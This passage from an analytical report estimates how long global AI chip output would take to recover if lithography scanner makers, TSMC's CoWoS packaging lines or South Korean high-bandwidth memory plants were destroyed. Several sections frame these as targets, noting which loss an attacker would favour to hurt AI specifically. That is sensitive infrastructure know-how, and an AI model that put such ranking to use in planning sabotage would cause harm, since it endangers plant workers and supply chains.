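| Scanners inside a fab | After about ten weeks | Three to four years at the same site, perhaps half that in other fabs |
| The plant that assembles scanners | After more than a year | One to three years |
| The supplier of the optics | After more than a year, or sooner if spare parts run out | Four years or more |

A fab that loses its scanners stops making advanced chips at once, but replacing them may not be the slowest part of the recovery. If the fab had 30 scanners, replacements would equal about four months of ASML's planned output for 2027, and ASML could divert them from other customers. If the building is lost too, Patel estimates that constructing a new fab takes two to three years. According to heise online, more than a year passes between the delivery of a scanner and the sale of chips from a new production line. Chipmakers with finished cleanrooms elsewhere could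 skip the construction and might restore the output in one and a half to two years.

The supply of scanners would limit recovery only if the losses were enormous. Patel estimates that chipmakers have 250 to 300 EUV scanners in all. Replacing all of them would take nearly three years of ASML's planned output.

Losing the plant that assembles scanners would not affect existing fabs. Suppliers provide about 80 percent of the value of ASML's materials, and their parts would pile up until assembly resumed, much as memory does when packaging stops. ASML already does some of the plant's work elsewhere. It takes each scanner apart for shipping and reassembles it at the customer's fab, and in recent years it has done some final testing there too. A scanner takes about four months to build, so a converted cleanroom might produce its first ones within a year.

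Restoring full output would take longer. ASML warns investors that it may have no alternative capacity after a major disruption. Engineers with the right skills are scarce, and ASML usually can't hire them from other industries. If new assembly halls take about as long to build as a fab, recovery would take two or three years. The campus that ASML began to build in September 2026 would shorten the recovery once it is running.

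Losing the optics supplier would cause the longest delay. Tom's Hardware reported that staff moved into the first completed building of Zeiss's expansion four years after the groundbreaking, but that building is for offices (Zeiss, 2026), so the four years do not show how long it would take to restore production. The expansion will provide about 25,000 square meters for production and related work, in buildings that will open in stages.

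A better guide is another optics factory in Germany, where Zeiss broke ground in March 2023. The plant, with areas for optics, coating and assembly, was still under construction in July 2026, more than three years later. Such buildings are slow to construct because vibration would spoil the work done inside.

The stages after construction add to the delay. If the factory takes three and a half years, the first mirrors six months to a year, and assembly of the first scanner four months, the first scanner with new optics would ship between four and five years after the loss. Chips made with it would go on sale more than a year after that. Zeiss built at a commercial pace, and governments facing the loss of the world's only supplier would surely spend whatever it took to go faster. Running some stages in parallel and refitting existing buildings might save a year or two, but a mirror would still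 take months to make.

This estimate assumes that Zeiss loses all its ability to make optics. Zeiss makes them at more than one site, and each new factory reduces the chance that a single event would stop all production.

### What the 2022 fire shows about recovery

A fire at an ASML factory in Berlin in early January 2022 is the closest thing to a test of these estimates. It burned about 200 square meters of a building where ASML makes scanner components. ASML (2022) reported four days later that it had restarted production of parts for its DUV machines. The fire had also damaged the area that made one EUV module, and ASML was still working out how to restore it.

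Later that month, Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, told investors that the damage was significant but that he expected no significant effect on the year's output of EUV scanners, Data Center Dynamics reports. He credited staff in Germany, the Netherlands and the United States with finding ways around the damage. ASML still forecast sales growth of about 20 percent in 2022.

This is good evidence that ASML can absorb the loss of part of one plant. A module that goes into every EUV scanner was affected, yet ASML expected to lose almost nothing. Damaging a single building would probably not stop scanner production for years.

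The 2022 fire is much weaker evidence of how ASML would recover from a total loss. The burned area was less than a hundredth of the production space that Zeiss is adding in one expansion. ASML's other plants, suppliers and skilled staff were unharmed, and Wennink credited the quick recovery to their help. An interruption of weeks or even months might also not show up in a full-year forecast, because ASML had until December to catch up. After an attack, unlike after an accident, ASML would have to consider whether it would be attacked again before putting new equipment into the same building.

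### The scanners already in use

The case for lithography requires both that recovery take a long time and that the loss of tools reduce the supply of AI chips. The argument for the second is much weaker.

At Patel's rate of 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, the 250 to 300 scanners already installed could support 71 to 86 gigawatts of chips a year if all of them were used for AI chips. That is about four times what a year's new scanners would add. If ASML stopped deliveries tomorrow, output would keep rising for about a year because fabs would still be installing the scanners that had just arrived.

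After that, output would grow more slowly than planned. If there were about 275 scanners at the start of 2026, ASML's plans imply about 340 at the end of 2026, 425 at the end of 2027 and 535 at the end of 2028, or growth of about 25 percent a year. The computing power of AI chips sold has been growing 2.5-fold a year, according to the Epoch AI estimate used earlier, so most of that growth must come from sources other than additional scanners, such as better chip designs, faster scanners, and AI's rising share of the fabs' output.

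Suppose that those other sources continue as before while scanner deliveries stop for $T$ years. Once the effect has worked through the fabs, output is lower than planned by a factor of $1.25^T$. The resulting delay is

$$\text{delay} = T\,\frac{\ln 1.25}{\ln 2.5} \approx 0.24\,T$$

Each year without new scanners would delay the output of AI chips by about three months. Output would end up about six months behind if the assembly plant took two years to recover, and about a year behind if the optics supplier took four. The complete halt in chip production considered earlier would delay output by a full year for each year it lasted.

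These estimates of the delay could be too low. AI can't keep taking a larger share of fab capacity forever, and Patel thinks there is little left to take from phones and computers. Chipmakers would also find it harder to move to their next generation of chips, some of which need more EUV passes. In the extreme case, where output could grow only by adding scanners, a year without deliveries would cause a full year's delay. Patel expects lithography to become the main constraint on AI chips in 2028 or 2029. If so, a loss around then would do more damage than one in 2026, when memory is still the scarcest input.

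The estimated delays could also be too long, because chipmakers can add capacity without buying new scanners. ASML sells upgrades that make existing scanners faster, and heise online reports strong interest in them. If the plants and staff that produce the upgrades survived, chipmakers could use them to make up for some of the missing machines.

### How long scanners run without service and parts

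All of this assumes the installed scanners keep working. There seems to be no public figure for how long an EUV scanner can run without ASML's help, so it is hard to say how much damage losing a supplier would do.

Public information suggests that scanners need constant attention. ASML's *Our business strategy* profiles an engineer who supports EUV scanners at a customer's fab. Teams there work around the clock, and each shift hands over a report on the previous 12 hours. The teams plan maintenance in advance and use data from the machines to spot faults before production stops. ASML has begun to use AI to diagnose faults, but it says newer and more complex systems such as EUV still rely heavily on human expertise. Its *Strategic report* calls maintenance and servicing critical to keeping the growing number of EUV scanners productive.

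ASML took in 8.2 billion euros from service and upgrades in 2025, a quarter of its sales. Chipmakers therefore pay a great deal to maintain and improve their machines. The figure covers every kind of machine ASML sells, so it can't be used to work out what an EUV scanner needs.

ASML's machines have lasted for decades with support, so their long life doesn't show that they could keep running without it. About 95 percent of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Nearly all of its PAS 5500 machines, a model from the early 1990s, still work. To keep them going until at least 2035, ASML has had to redesign obsolete electronics and recover knowledge lost when its engineers retired. An EUV scanner is far more complicated than a PAS 5500 and would probably need such help much sooner.

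Fabs would run short of support engineers and spare parts at different times. The engineers work at or near the fabs, so they would still be there if an assembly plant in another country stopped working. ASML says they solve about 95 percent of problems locally, and some customers could take over more of the routine work. Spare parts are harder to replace, because many of them come from the same suppliers as the parts for new scanners. After the 2022 fire, ASML had to consider both its production plan and its service to existing customers, because both required the same module.

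This overlap would help if only the assembly plant were lost. The suppliers would still be making parts for about 85 scanners a year, and ASML could send those parts to the fabs as spares. Each year's parts would be enough to build one scanner for every four in use, probably far more than maintenance requires. Losing the optics supplier would be worse, because production of both new scanners and replacement optics would stop. Fabs could then use the spares they had in stock, repair what they could, and take parts from some scanners to keep the others running.

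How much this matters depends on how quickly existing scanners would go out of service. Suppose the optics supplier took four years to recover and the fabs lost half a percent of their scanners each month for lack of parts. After four years they would still have 79 percent, and the output of AI chips would be about 15 months behind plan instead of a year. If they lost 2 percent a month, they would have only 38 percent left, and output would be about two years behind, with the loss of old scanners contributing as much to the delay as the lack of new ones.

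## The case for advanced packaging as the most AI-specific bottleneck

Losing TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines would cut deliveries of AI accelerators after about two months and leave most phones and computers unaffected, while losing lithography would slowly hold back every kind of advanced chip. An attacker who wanted to hurt AI and little else would therefore look at packaging first. The main objection is that packaging lines are easier to replace than scanners or fabs. That is clearly true of a single plant, but replacing every line TSMC runs would probably take about two years, or three if the buildings meant for its expansion were also lost.

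### Why most of the damage would fall on AI

The case rests on AI's share of CoWoS, which was over 90 percent in 2025. Most phone and laptop processors use other kinds of packaging. Chen and Chen report in *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27* that Nvidia alone has booked over half of TSMC's capacity for those two years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, which covers 2024 and 2025, describes CoWoS capacity as "essentially controlled by TSMC".

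TSMC could survive the loss of its advanced packaging. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026), a news item from a Taiwanese market research firm, puts advanced packaging at about 10 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025. TSMC would also lose orders for logic dies that nobody could package, but other customers are waiting for those production slots. Memory makers could switch some HBM production back to ordinary memory, which is also scarce. Phone and computer makers might even find chips easier to buy for a while, which would not happen after the loss of a fab or a memory plant.

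All this assumes that only CoWoS is lost. Supply-chain sources quoted in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) report that Nvidia and Apple are the dominant users of TSMC's most advanced production and packaging. Apple's phone processors use a different TSMC packaging process, and if that process were lost too, iPhone production would also fall.

### From interposer to finished package

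TSMC first makes the interposer, which in the original version of CoWoS is a slice of silicon with wiring but no transistors, so older lithography machines can print it. TSMC etches deep holes into a silicon wafer, fills them with copper to carry signals and power to the other side, and adds several layers of fine wiring on top.

Next, machines place tested logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on the interposer, each on thousands of tiny solder bumps. Heat melts the solder into joints, and resin fills the gaps beneath the chips so that the joints don't crack as the package warms and cools. TSMC then grinds away the back of the wafer until the copper shows, adds larger bumps there, and cuts the wafer into separate modules.

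The packager mounts each module on a substrate, a stiff board with coarser wiring that spreads the connections far enough apart for a normal circuit board. It then attaches a lid to carry away heat and tests the finished part. Very large silicon slabs are hard to make, so Nvidia's recent accelerators use a newer version of the process in which small silicon bridges, set in resin, replace most of the slab.

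Ordinary packaging puts the chip straight onto the substrate, which has too little room for HBM's connections. A stack of HBM4, the newest type, has 2,048 data lines, compared with 64 on a standard PC memory module. An accelerator with eight stacks has more than 16,000. The wires on an interposer can be less than a thousandth of a millimeter wide, about a tenth the width of those on a substrate.

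A designer can avoid the interposer by giving up HBM. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card whose memory chips sit around the processor on a circuit board, moves about 1.8 terabytes a second between memory and processor. The B300, an accelerator from the same generation, moves 8 terabytes a second. Running a large language model mostly means reading its weights from memory repeatedly, so the design without HBM would be several times slower at that job. A country that lost CoWoS could still use its idle logic capacity to build such chips in large numbers, and probably would. They would make up for some of the loss, but would need a lot more electricity and networking.

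CoWoS packages are also getting bigger. The largest area a scanner can print in one exposure, called a reticle, is about 860 square millimeters. TSMC now makes packages of 5.5 reticles in volume, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026), and a 12-inch wafer fits fewer than 15 of them. For 2028, TSMC plans packages of 14 reticles, each with about ten large logic dies and 20 HBM stacks. The number of packages is therefore growing more slowly than capacity measured in wafers.

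### How much capacity there is, and where

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity. The table gives outside estimates, with the yearly increase worked out from the middle of each range.

| End of year | TSMC's capacity, wafers a month | Increase over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 23,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 32,500 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 120,000–140,000 | 60,000 |
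| 2027 (forecast) | at least 200,000 | at least 70,000 |

The figures up to 2025 are the ones Epoch AI uses. The 2026 forecast comes from institutional investors, as reported in *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (TrendForce, 2026). The 2027 figure is market talk reported in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). None of these figures is firm, but they are consistent with one another. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) gives TSMC's target as 125,000 wafers a month. Investors' separate forecast of 1.3 million wafers for all of 2026 averages 108,000 a month, which is about right if the monthly figure rises from near 70,000 to near 130,000 over the year.

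Earlier forecasts were much too low. In mid-2025 the trade newspaper DIGITIMES expected TSMC to have CoWoS capacity of 88,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and thought shortages that year fairly unlikely. TSMC is now on course for about 50 percent more than that. Even so, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, still called CoWoS "extremely tight" in July, according to Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. In August Jun He, the TSMC vice president in charge of packaging, said that capacity had nearly caught up with demand, but the October report that TSMC might raise CoWoS prices by as much as 20 percent suggests that supply is still somewhat short. Memory has meanwhile become the scarcer input.

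TSMC no longer has nearly all of the capacity. Independent packaging companies are expected to add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, bringing the industry total to nearly 200,000 and leaving TSMC with about 70 percent. The independents include Amkor, an American company with large plants in South Korea, and SPIL, which belongs to ASE of Taiwan.

TSMC's own CoWoS lines are in Taiwan, and its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona is not due until 2029. There seems to be no public breakdown of the independents' capacity by country. If half of that capacity is in Taiwan, Taiwan has about 85 percent of the total.

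### How fast TSMC could replace its lines

CoWoS lines need no EUV scanners, so each unit of capacity costs much less than it would in a fab. StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of TSMC's July results call, shows that the company plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, with 10 to 20 percent going to packaging, testing and mask-making combined. TSMC is therefore spending at most about $13 billion that year on the largest expansion of packaging so far. A government that had just lost its supply of AI chips could easily raise that much.

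Paying more does little to shorten delivery times. In July, packaging tools took at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reported up to eight months. There is no public figure for how long TSMC then needs to install the tools in an existing building and produce good packages with them. Three or four months seems a reasonable guess, which would bring the total from order to output to about a year. Diverting tools that other customers had already ordered could cut that to perhaps six months.

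The larger limit is how many tools the equipment makers can build. Suppose that TSMC lost every CoWoS line it had at the end of 2026, about 130,000 wafers a month, and that the independents kept their 55,000. Suppose also that all the tools and floor space meant for growth in 2027 went into replacing what was lost, at the planned pace of 70,000 wafers a month per year. The time needed to return to the earlier total of 185,000 is

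$$\frac{185{,}000 - 55{,}000}{70{,}000} \approx 1.9 \text{ years}$$

or about 22 months. Over that period the industry would average about 65 percent of its earlier output. Equipment makers working flat out, with governments behind them, might beat this pace. But the first few months would be worse than the average suggests, with only the independents running, and at the end of the 22 months TSMC would still be well short of the 200,000 or more it had planned to reach by then.

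If TSMC also lost the buildings it had prepared for expansion, it would have to build new ones first. The Arizona plan, reported in April 2026 for a plant in 2029, allows about three years for this at a commercial pace. Tools could arrive during construction, so full recovery might take three years rather than five.

Packaging is a weak target for anyone who can't stop nearly all of it. TSMC has ten advanced packaging plants, and if it lost one of average size, about ten weeks of planned growth would replace the output.

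Deliveries could catch up after a month's stoppage, as in the earlier example, but probably not if recovery took two years. Memory makers wouldn't stockpile high-bandwidth memory for two years when they could sell ordinary memory instead, and chips designed in 2026 would be out of date by 2028.

### Moving a chip to another packager

Customers have alternatives to TSMC's CoWoS, which has been in short supply since 2023. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) describes them already turning to SPIL, Amkor and Intel. Intel's process, EMIB, replaces the interposer with small silicon bridges set into the substrate beneath the edges of neighboring chips, and Intel can do this in the United States. SPIL has a related process called FOEB.

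Intel is level with TSMC or slightly ahead on package size. It says EMIB-T, the newest version of its technology, supports packages of more than six reticles today and will support more than 12 by 2028. Those figures describe what the technology allows, but TSMC has the production record, making 5.5-reticle packages for several AI customers with yields above 98 percent. TSMC doesn't seem to mind the competition. It told an analyst in July that rival packaging helps it sell more wafers, because customers are short of packaging. So it would probably be glad to send its logic dies to Intel or Amkor if it lost its own packaging lines.

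Switching packaging processes is difficult because a chip and its package are designed together. The position of every bump, the route the power takes, and the way the package bends as it heats up all depend on the packaging process. A chip designed for CoWoS would need at least a new substrate and a new round of tests before Intel could package it, and might need changes to the silicon.

No company has published how long such a switch takes, so this estimate is based on normal development schedules. TrendForce says designers finalize most chips one to three years before production, though it is describing the difficulty of leaving TSMC's 3-nanometer fabs, not its packaging lines. TSMC plans to settle its tests and test conditions a year before a new package enters mass production. It takes about a year to develop each generation of CoWoS, down from two years. Switching to EMIB would therefore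 probably take a year or more, and moving to an independent packager's close copy of CoWoS perhaps half that.

That is about as long as TSMC would need to get its first replacement lines running. Alternative suppliers would help early in the recovery only if designers had qualified their chips with them before the loss. Some designers are doing this now because they can't get enough CoWoS, so the shortage is making the packaging supply harder to cut.

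Inexperienced packagers also waste parts. If a new line's yield were 90 percent instead of 98.5 percent, 100 sets of dies and memory would make 90 accelerators instead of 98 or 99. Extra packaging capacity can't make up for the lost accelerators while memory is scarce.

### Substrates and glass cloth

Every alternative to CoWoS still needs a substrate. Its core is glass cloth soaked in resin, with many thin layers of insulating film and copper wiring built up on both sides. The film is usually Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), named after the Japanese food company that makes nearly all of it. Large packages also need T-glass, a cloth that barely expands when heated. With ordinary cloth, the substrate would bend more than the silicon on top of it, and joints would break. Nittobo, also Japanese, makes most of the world's T-glass.

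These materials already limit who can build accelerators. TrendForce reports that Nvidia anticipated the shortages and secured T-glass, substrates and circuit boards early, while Google was slower to secure parts and its growth suffered. Wu (2026) observes in *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment* that by September 2026 the limit on substrate supply had shifted from materials to the machines that make substrates.

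Nobody has published recovery times for a substrate or glass plant. The best clue is He's forecast in August that ABF substrates would stay in short supply for the next few years, although he thought packaging capacity had almost caught up with demand. An industry that needs years to expand during a boom would probably need at least as long to replace a major plant. This isn't conclusive, because suppliers may be expanding slowly for fear of building too much, and they would hesitate less after a disaster that left customers desperate.

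Switching suppliers also takes time. He complained that materials from different suppliers behave differently under heat and stress, which makes the packaging process harder to control. TSMC would have to test each substitute before using it in packages that cost tens of thousands of dollars.

Substrates and glass cloth would probably recover more slowly than the packaging lines, and losing them would also disable the alternatives to CoWoS. But they fit poorly with the argument that packaging is the most AI-specific bottleneck, because processors for PCs and ordinary servers also use ABF substrates, so the loss would spread well beyond AI.

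### Earthquakes, a fire and a resin shortage

Earthquakes in Taiwan have given TSMC's plants only a mild test. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70 percent of its fab tools running again within ten hours and all of them within three days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024). The loss was about $92 million after insurance. A magnitude 6.4 earthquake in January 2025 cost NT$5.3 billion (about $160 million), less than 1 percent of a quarter's revenue, and TSMC (2025) kept its forecast for the year.

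Neither earthquake caused structural damage, and most of the cost came from wafers that TSMC had to scrap. The quick recoveries show that its buildings are strong and its staff well practiced. They are little help in estimating how long it would take to replace a plant, because TSMC didn't have to replace one.

In November 2026 an explosion and fire at a Panasonic factory in Taiwan killed two people and injured five. Evertiq's *Two dead after Panasonic CCL plant fire* (2026) reports that the factory makes laminate for the high-speed circuit boards on which finished packages sit, and supplies about 4 percent of the world's high-end laminate. Panasonic makes the same family of laminates at four other sites and had announced an expansion at two of them the week before the fire. The Taiwanese unit also makes packaging materials, according to Evertiq's *Five injured, two missing in fire at Panasonic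 CCL plant in Taiwan* (2026), but the 4 percent refers to board laminate. Deliveries were already slow, so even this small loss may delay some AI servers, but it is too small to show what would happen if a main supplier disappeared.

The closest precedent for that is from July 1993, when an explosion stopped a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan that made about 60 percent of the world's supply of an epoxy resin used to encase chips. Sumitomo first expected the plant to be down for at least six months. Tech Monitor reported that distributors were soon asking $65 to $72 for a memory module that had cost $33 at the start of the previous week, although large manufacturers had plenty of stock and the other resin makers had spare capacity. Small computer makers, which had no such stocks, were the most exposed.

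The shortage never came. Sumitomo was producing again by the start of December, and the American industry association said the danger had passed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted*. Replacement supply and existing stocks explain why. Other Japanese producers agreed to supply more than half of Sumitomo's usual output, Tech Monitor reported, so the world was short of less than 30 percent of its normal needs. Most companies held one or two months' supply, enough to cover that shortfall for roughly three to seven months, and the plant was down for less than five months.

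Chipmakers got through the 1993 resin shortage mainly because other producers had spare capacity and there was resin in warehouses. With CoWoS, independent packaging companies have few idle lines, and nobody can store packaging in advance except as finished accelerators. The resin was also a standard compound that any chipmaker could buy from any producer. The industry even managed without Dow Chemical, which had closed its own resin plant two years earlier and refused to reopen it unless Sumitomo promised to buy five years' output. If TSMC's lines were lost, AI companies would probably have to accept terms like Dow's from anyone who could package their chips.

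## The case for high-bandwidth memory as the tightest bottleneck

Packaging capacity has nearly caught up with demand, but high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is sold out, so any loss of supply would cut deliveries of AI accelerators almost in proportion. Two South Korean companies make more than four-fifths of the world's HBM. The main objection is that memory makers could convert lines that now make ordinary memory, and designers could build accelerators that use less HBM. Both measures would help a great deal if one plant were lost, but much less if South Korea's whole memory industry were lost, because most of the convertible lines are there too.

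### Three makers, two of them South Korean

The table combines two market estimates for 2026. The HBM shares come from the research firm Counterpoint, as reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). The shares of all DRAM come from TrendForce, as reported in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026).

| Maker | Share of HBM revenue, second quarter | Share of all DRAM revenue, third quarter | Where it makes HBM |
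|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 50% | 28.7% | South Korea |
| Samsung | 33% | 37.8% | South Korea |
| Micron | 18% | 20.6% | Mainly Taiwan and Japan |

The ranking of HBM suppliers is changing quickly. Samsung had only 21 percent of HBM revenue in the first quarter, but the investment firm Bernstein estimates that it overtook SK Hynix in the third, with $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). The two companies' combined share hardly moves, however. The bank UBS expects them to ship 80 percent of HBM in 2027, measured by storage capacity.

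Neither Samsung nor SK Hynix seems to publish the share of its HBM that comes from South Korea, but it is probably close to 100 percent. Bernstein works out both companies' HBM sales from South Korean export statistics, a method that would fail if they made much of it elsewhere. Samsung also makes its ordinary DRAM in South Korea. SK Hynix has a large plant in China that makes ordinary DRAM, and is building one in the United States to stack HBM. Micron makes no memory in South Korea, and its DRAM comes from Taiwan, Japan and the United States.

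### How HBM is made, and why it uses so many wafers

HBM starts as DRAM wafers, which a memory fab prints and etches much as a logic fab does its own wafers. The maker then adds thousands of vertical connections to each wafer to link one die to the next. These are copper-filled holes like those in an interposer. Machines grind the back of the wafer until it is 30 to 40 micrometers thick, thinner than a human hair, and cut it into dies.

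Other machines stack 8 or 12 memory dies on a base die, which manages the traffic between the stack and the accelerator. For HBM4, the newest type, the base die comes from a logic process rather than a memory process. The memory maker bonds the layers, fills the gaps, and tests the finished stack at full speed before shipping it to the packager. Nvidia's B300 carries eight stacks of 12, or 96 memory dies.

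A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. One reason is that the vertical connections and the very wide data interface take up space, so a die of a given size holds less memory. The other is waste, because one bad die or joint can ruin a whole stack. If each layer has a 99 percent chance of being good, a stack of 12 works

$$0.99^{12} \approx 89\%$$

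of the time, and at 98 percent per layer the figure drops to 78 percent.

Memory makers don't publish their yields, but Valyu, a data provider, puts them at 55 to 75 percent for HBM and 85 to 95 percent for ordinary DRAM. HBM needs roughly three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. At the middle of each yield range, HBM's lower yield accounts for a factor of about 1.4, so its larger dies must account for a factor of about 2.1. CEPA, a Washington think tank, puts the overall ratio at roughly two instead of three. A lower ratio would mean giving up less ordinary DRAM to replace lost HBM by converting production lines.

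### How memory became the scarcest input

Memory replaced packaging as the main limit on accelerator production in 2025, partly because each new chip needed far more of it. The four largest American chip designers spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase.

The shortage then spread to ordinary memory because the makers had shifted wafers to HBM. Herbst reports that the contract price of a common DDR5 chip, used in PCs and servers, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

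A price increase of that size should bring every idle line into use, but manufacturers have almost no spare capacity. Counterpoint estimates that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments, measured in bits, grew only about 4 percent (박, 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*). SK Hynix had an operating margin of 80 percent that quarter (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*), and a company earning that much on each sale would not leave machines idle.

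Customers have responded by signing long contracts. SK Hynix has agreements with 14 major customers that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Samsung is moving 60 to 70 percent of its capacity into binding multiyear deals (Chen 2026, *Samsung*). These contracts allocate memory without increasing the supply. The head of Team Group says the company can't get enough memory even with contracts and has to pay 30 to 50 percent extra on the open market.

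The makers all expect the shortage to last. SK Hynix's chief executive expects 2027 to be the worst year and the shortage to continue until 2030, according to Roach (2026), in *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*. Samsung expects it to persist through 2028, and so does Micron, according to Swain (2026), in *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*. These companies know their own building plans best, but they are selling multiyear contracts, and customers who fear a long shortage will pay more for them.

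Forecasters with less of a commercial stake are more divided about how long the shortage will last. The research firm IDC (2026) expects it to last beyond 2027 in key parts of the market. The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap to narrow significantly in 2027 and sees a possible downturn in 2029 (Chiang 2026, *Sigmaintell*). *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang 2026) describes investors who also doubt the shortage will last. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects new fabs to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028, and points out that new supply has ended every previous memory boom.

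The case for memory as the tightest bottleneck is therefore strong for 2027 and uncertain after that. In a glut, an attacker would have to destroy all the surplus capacity before accelerator deliveries fell.

### Losing the fabs compared with losing the stacking lines

HBM production depends on memory fabs and stacking plants, which have different recovery times. A new memory fab costs $15 billion to $20 billion and typically takes several years to start operating, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. A stacking plant is much cheaper. SK Hynix's Indiana plant will cost $3.87 billion, according to EnkiAI's *SK Hynix DRAM Capacity, $26.5 B IPO Funds $3.87 B Indiana Plant*.

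The American plant will not be especially quick to build, though. SK Hynix broke ground in April 2026 and plans to start mass production in the second half of 2028, 27 to 32 months later. That is a commercial schedule for a new building in a country where the company has no such plant. Stacking lines in an existing cleanroom might be running again in about a year, as with TSMC's CoWoS packaging, since the work is similar. Replacing every stacking line in South Korea would take longer, because the equipment makers could not build so many tools at once.

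The two parts also differ in how much of their output goes to AI. The stacking lines serve AI almost exclusively, while the memory fabs mostly make other things. If Micron kept its 18 percent share, Bernstein's estimates imply total HBM revenue of about $20 billion in the third quarter, a tenth of the $193 billion that TrendForce reports for all DRAM. Suppose that a gigabyte of HBM sold for about as much as an average gigabyte of DRAM. HBM would then be a tenth of all the gigabytes, and its share of the wafers would be

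$$\frac{3 \times 0.10}{3 \times 0.10 + 0.90} = 25\%$$

If HBM sold for twice the average price, it would use only about 15 percent of the world's DRAM wafers. Either way, at least three-quarters of them become ordinary memory for servers, PCs, phones and cars.

Losing only the South Korean stacking lines, like losing CoWoS, might even help the makers of those products. The world's supply of ordinary memory would rise by about a quarter if SK Hynix and Samsung switched their HBM wafers to it. AI companies would want the fabs to keep making HBM dies and store them until new stacking lines were ready, but would have to outbid buyers of ordinary memory.

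The start lag would be short whether the halt came in stacking or at the memory fabs. A halt in packaging would reduce deliveries after about two months, and a halt in stacking would take that long plus however long the packagers' stocks of memory lasted. A halt at the memory fabs might take another month or two, because the stacking lines could keep working on wafers that were already finished.

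### Converting ordinary memory lines

Memory makers can switch wafers between HBM and ordinary DRAM because the early manufacturing steps are nearly the same. 권, citing TrendForce, reports that SK Hynix moved some of its capacity to ordinary server and low-power memory in 2026 while problems with the timing of HBM4's data signals delayed its customers' approval.

Switching towards HBM is harder. The maker needs tools for etching the vertical connections, grinding, stacking and testing, and customers must approve the memory before they put it into an expensive package. Problems with HBM4 delayed SK Hynix's full production until the third quarter, even though the company had led the market for years. A company already making approved HBM can expand much faster. Samsung began shipping HBM4 in February and raised its share of HBM revenue by 12 percentage points in the second quarter.

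No one has published how long a full conversion would take. A DRAM wafer needs roughly three months in the fab, and stacking and testing add several weeks, so the first extra HBM would be unlikely to appear in less than four or five months, even if the tools were in place. If the maker had to order tools, a year to 18 months seems more likely.

Price would be less of an obstacle than time. Counterpoint puts the average price of DRAM in the third quarter at $1.90 per gigabit, or about $15 a gigabyte. A wafer yields only a third as many gigabytes of HBM as of ordinary DRAM, so HBM would have to sell for about $46 a gigabyte to earn as much per wafer. The memory in a B300 would then cost about $13,000. AI companies could afford that, while phone and PC makers are already struggling with current prices.

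How much HBM output chipmakers could recover by converting ordinary DRAM lines depends on what output is lost. The table assumes that HBM takes a quarter of the world's DRAM wafers and that, in the worst case, Micron would convert half of its ordinary lines.

| Loss | HBM supply left at first | After conversion | Supply of ordinary memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines making a fifth of the world's HBM | 80% | 100% within about a year | Down about 7% |
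| All stacking lines in South Korea | 18% | Little gain, because stacking is what's missing | Up about a quarter |
| All memory fabs in South Korea | 18% | About 50% after 12 to 18 months | Down about three-quarters |

In the first case, the makers have plenty of surviving lines to convert. They would need to give up only about 7 percent of ordinary memory output, though buyers of phones and computers would notice even that in the current market.

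In the last case, losing the fabs would also remove most of the lines that could replace them, because South Korean companies make about two-thirds of the world's ordinary DRAM. Of the remaining producers, only Micron makes HBM for the American market. China's CXMT has 9 percent of DRAM revenue, but its HBM is not an option for American accelerators. Out of every 100 DRAM wafers, Micron now uses roughly 4.5 for HBM and 16 for ordinary memory. Converting half of the 16 would give it about 12.5 for HBM, half of the 25 that the world's HBM used before. If HBM takes only 15 percent of wafers rather than 25, the same conversion would restore nearly four-fifths of the supply. That would require more stacking lines than Micron has ever run, so 50 percent is the safer guess.

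Most of the damage would be to the supply of phones and computers. IDC already expects smartphone shipments to fall 16.7 percent in 2026, and Apple has reportedly cut component orders for its newest iPhones after raising their starting prices by $100. Supplies of ordinary memory were tight at the time, but not collapsing. If South Korea's fabs were lost and Micron converted half of its lines, only about a quarter of the ordinary memory supply would remain, or perhaps a third if SK Hynix's Chinese plant kept running. Makers could put less memory in each phone and PC, but they would still have to make far fewer of them.

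Losing ordinary memory would also hurt AI companies. CSIS cites projections that data centers will use about 70 percent of the world's memory output in 2026, far more than HBM alone could account for. Accelerators sit in servers that need ordinary memory, so a government that switched every surviving production line to HBM would soon run short of servers for its new accelerators.

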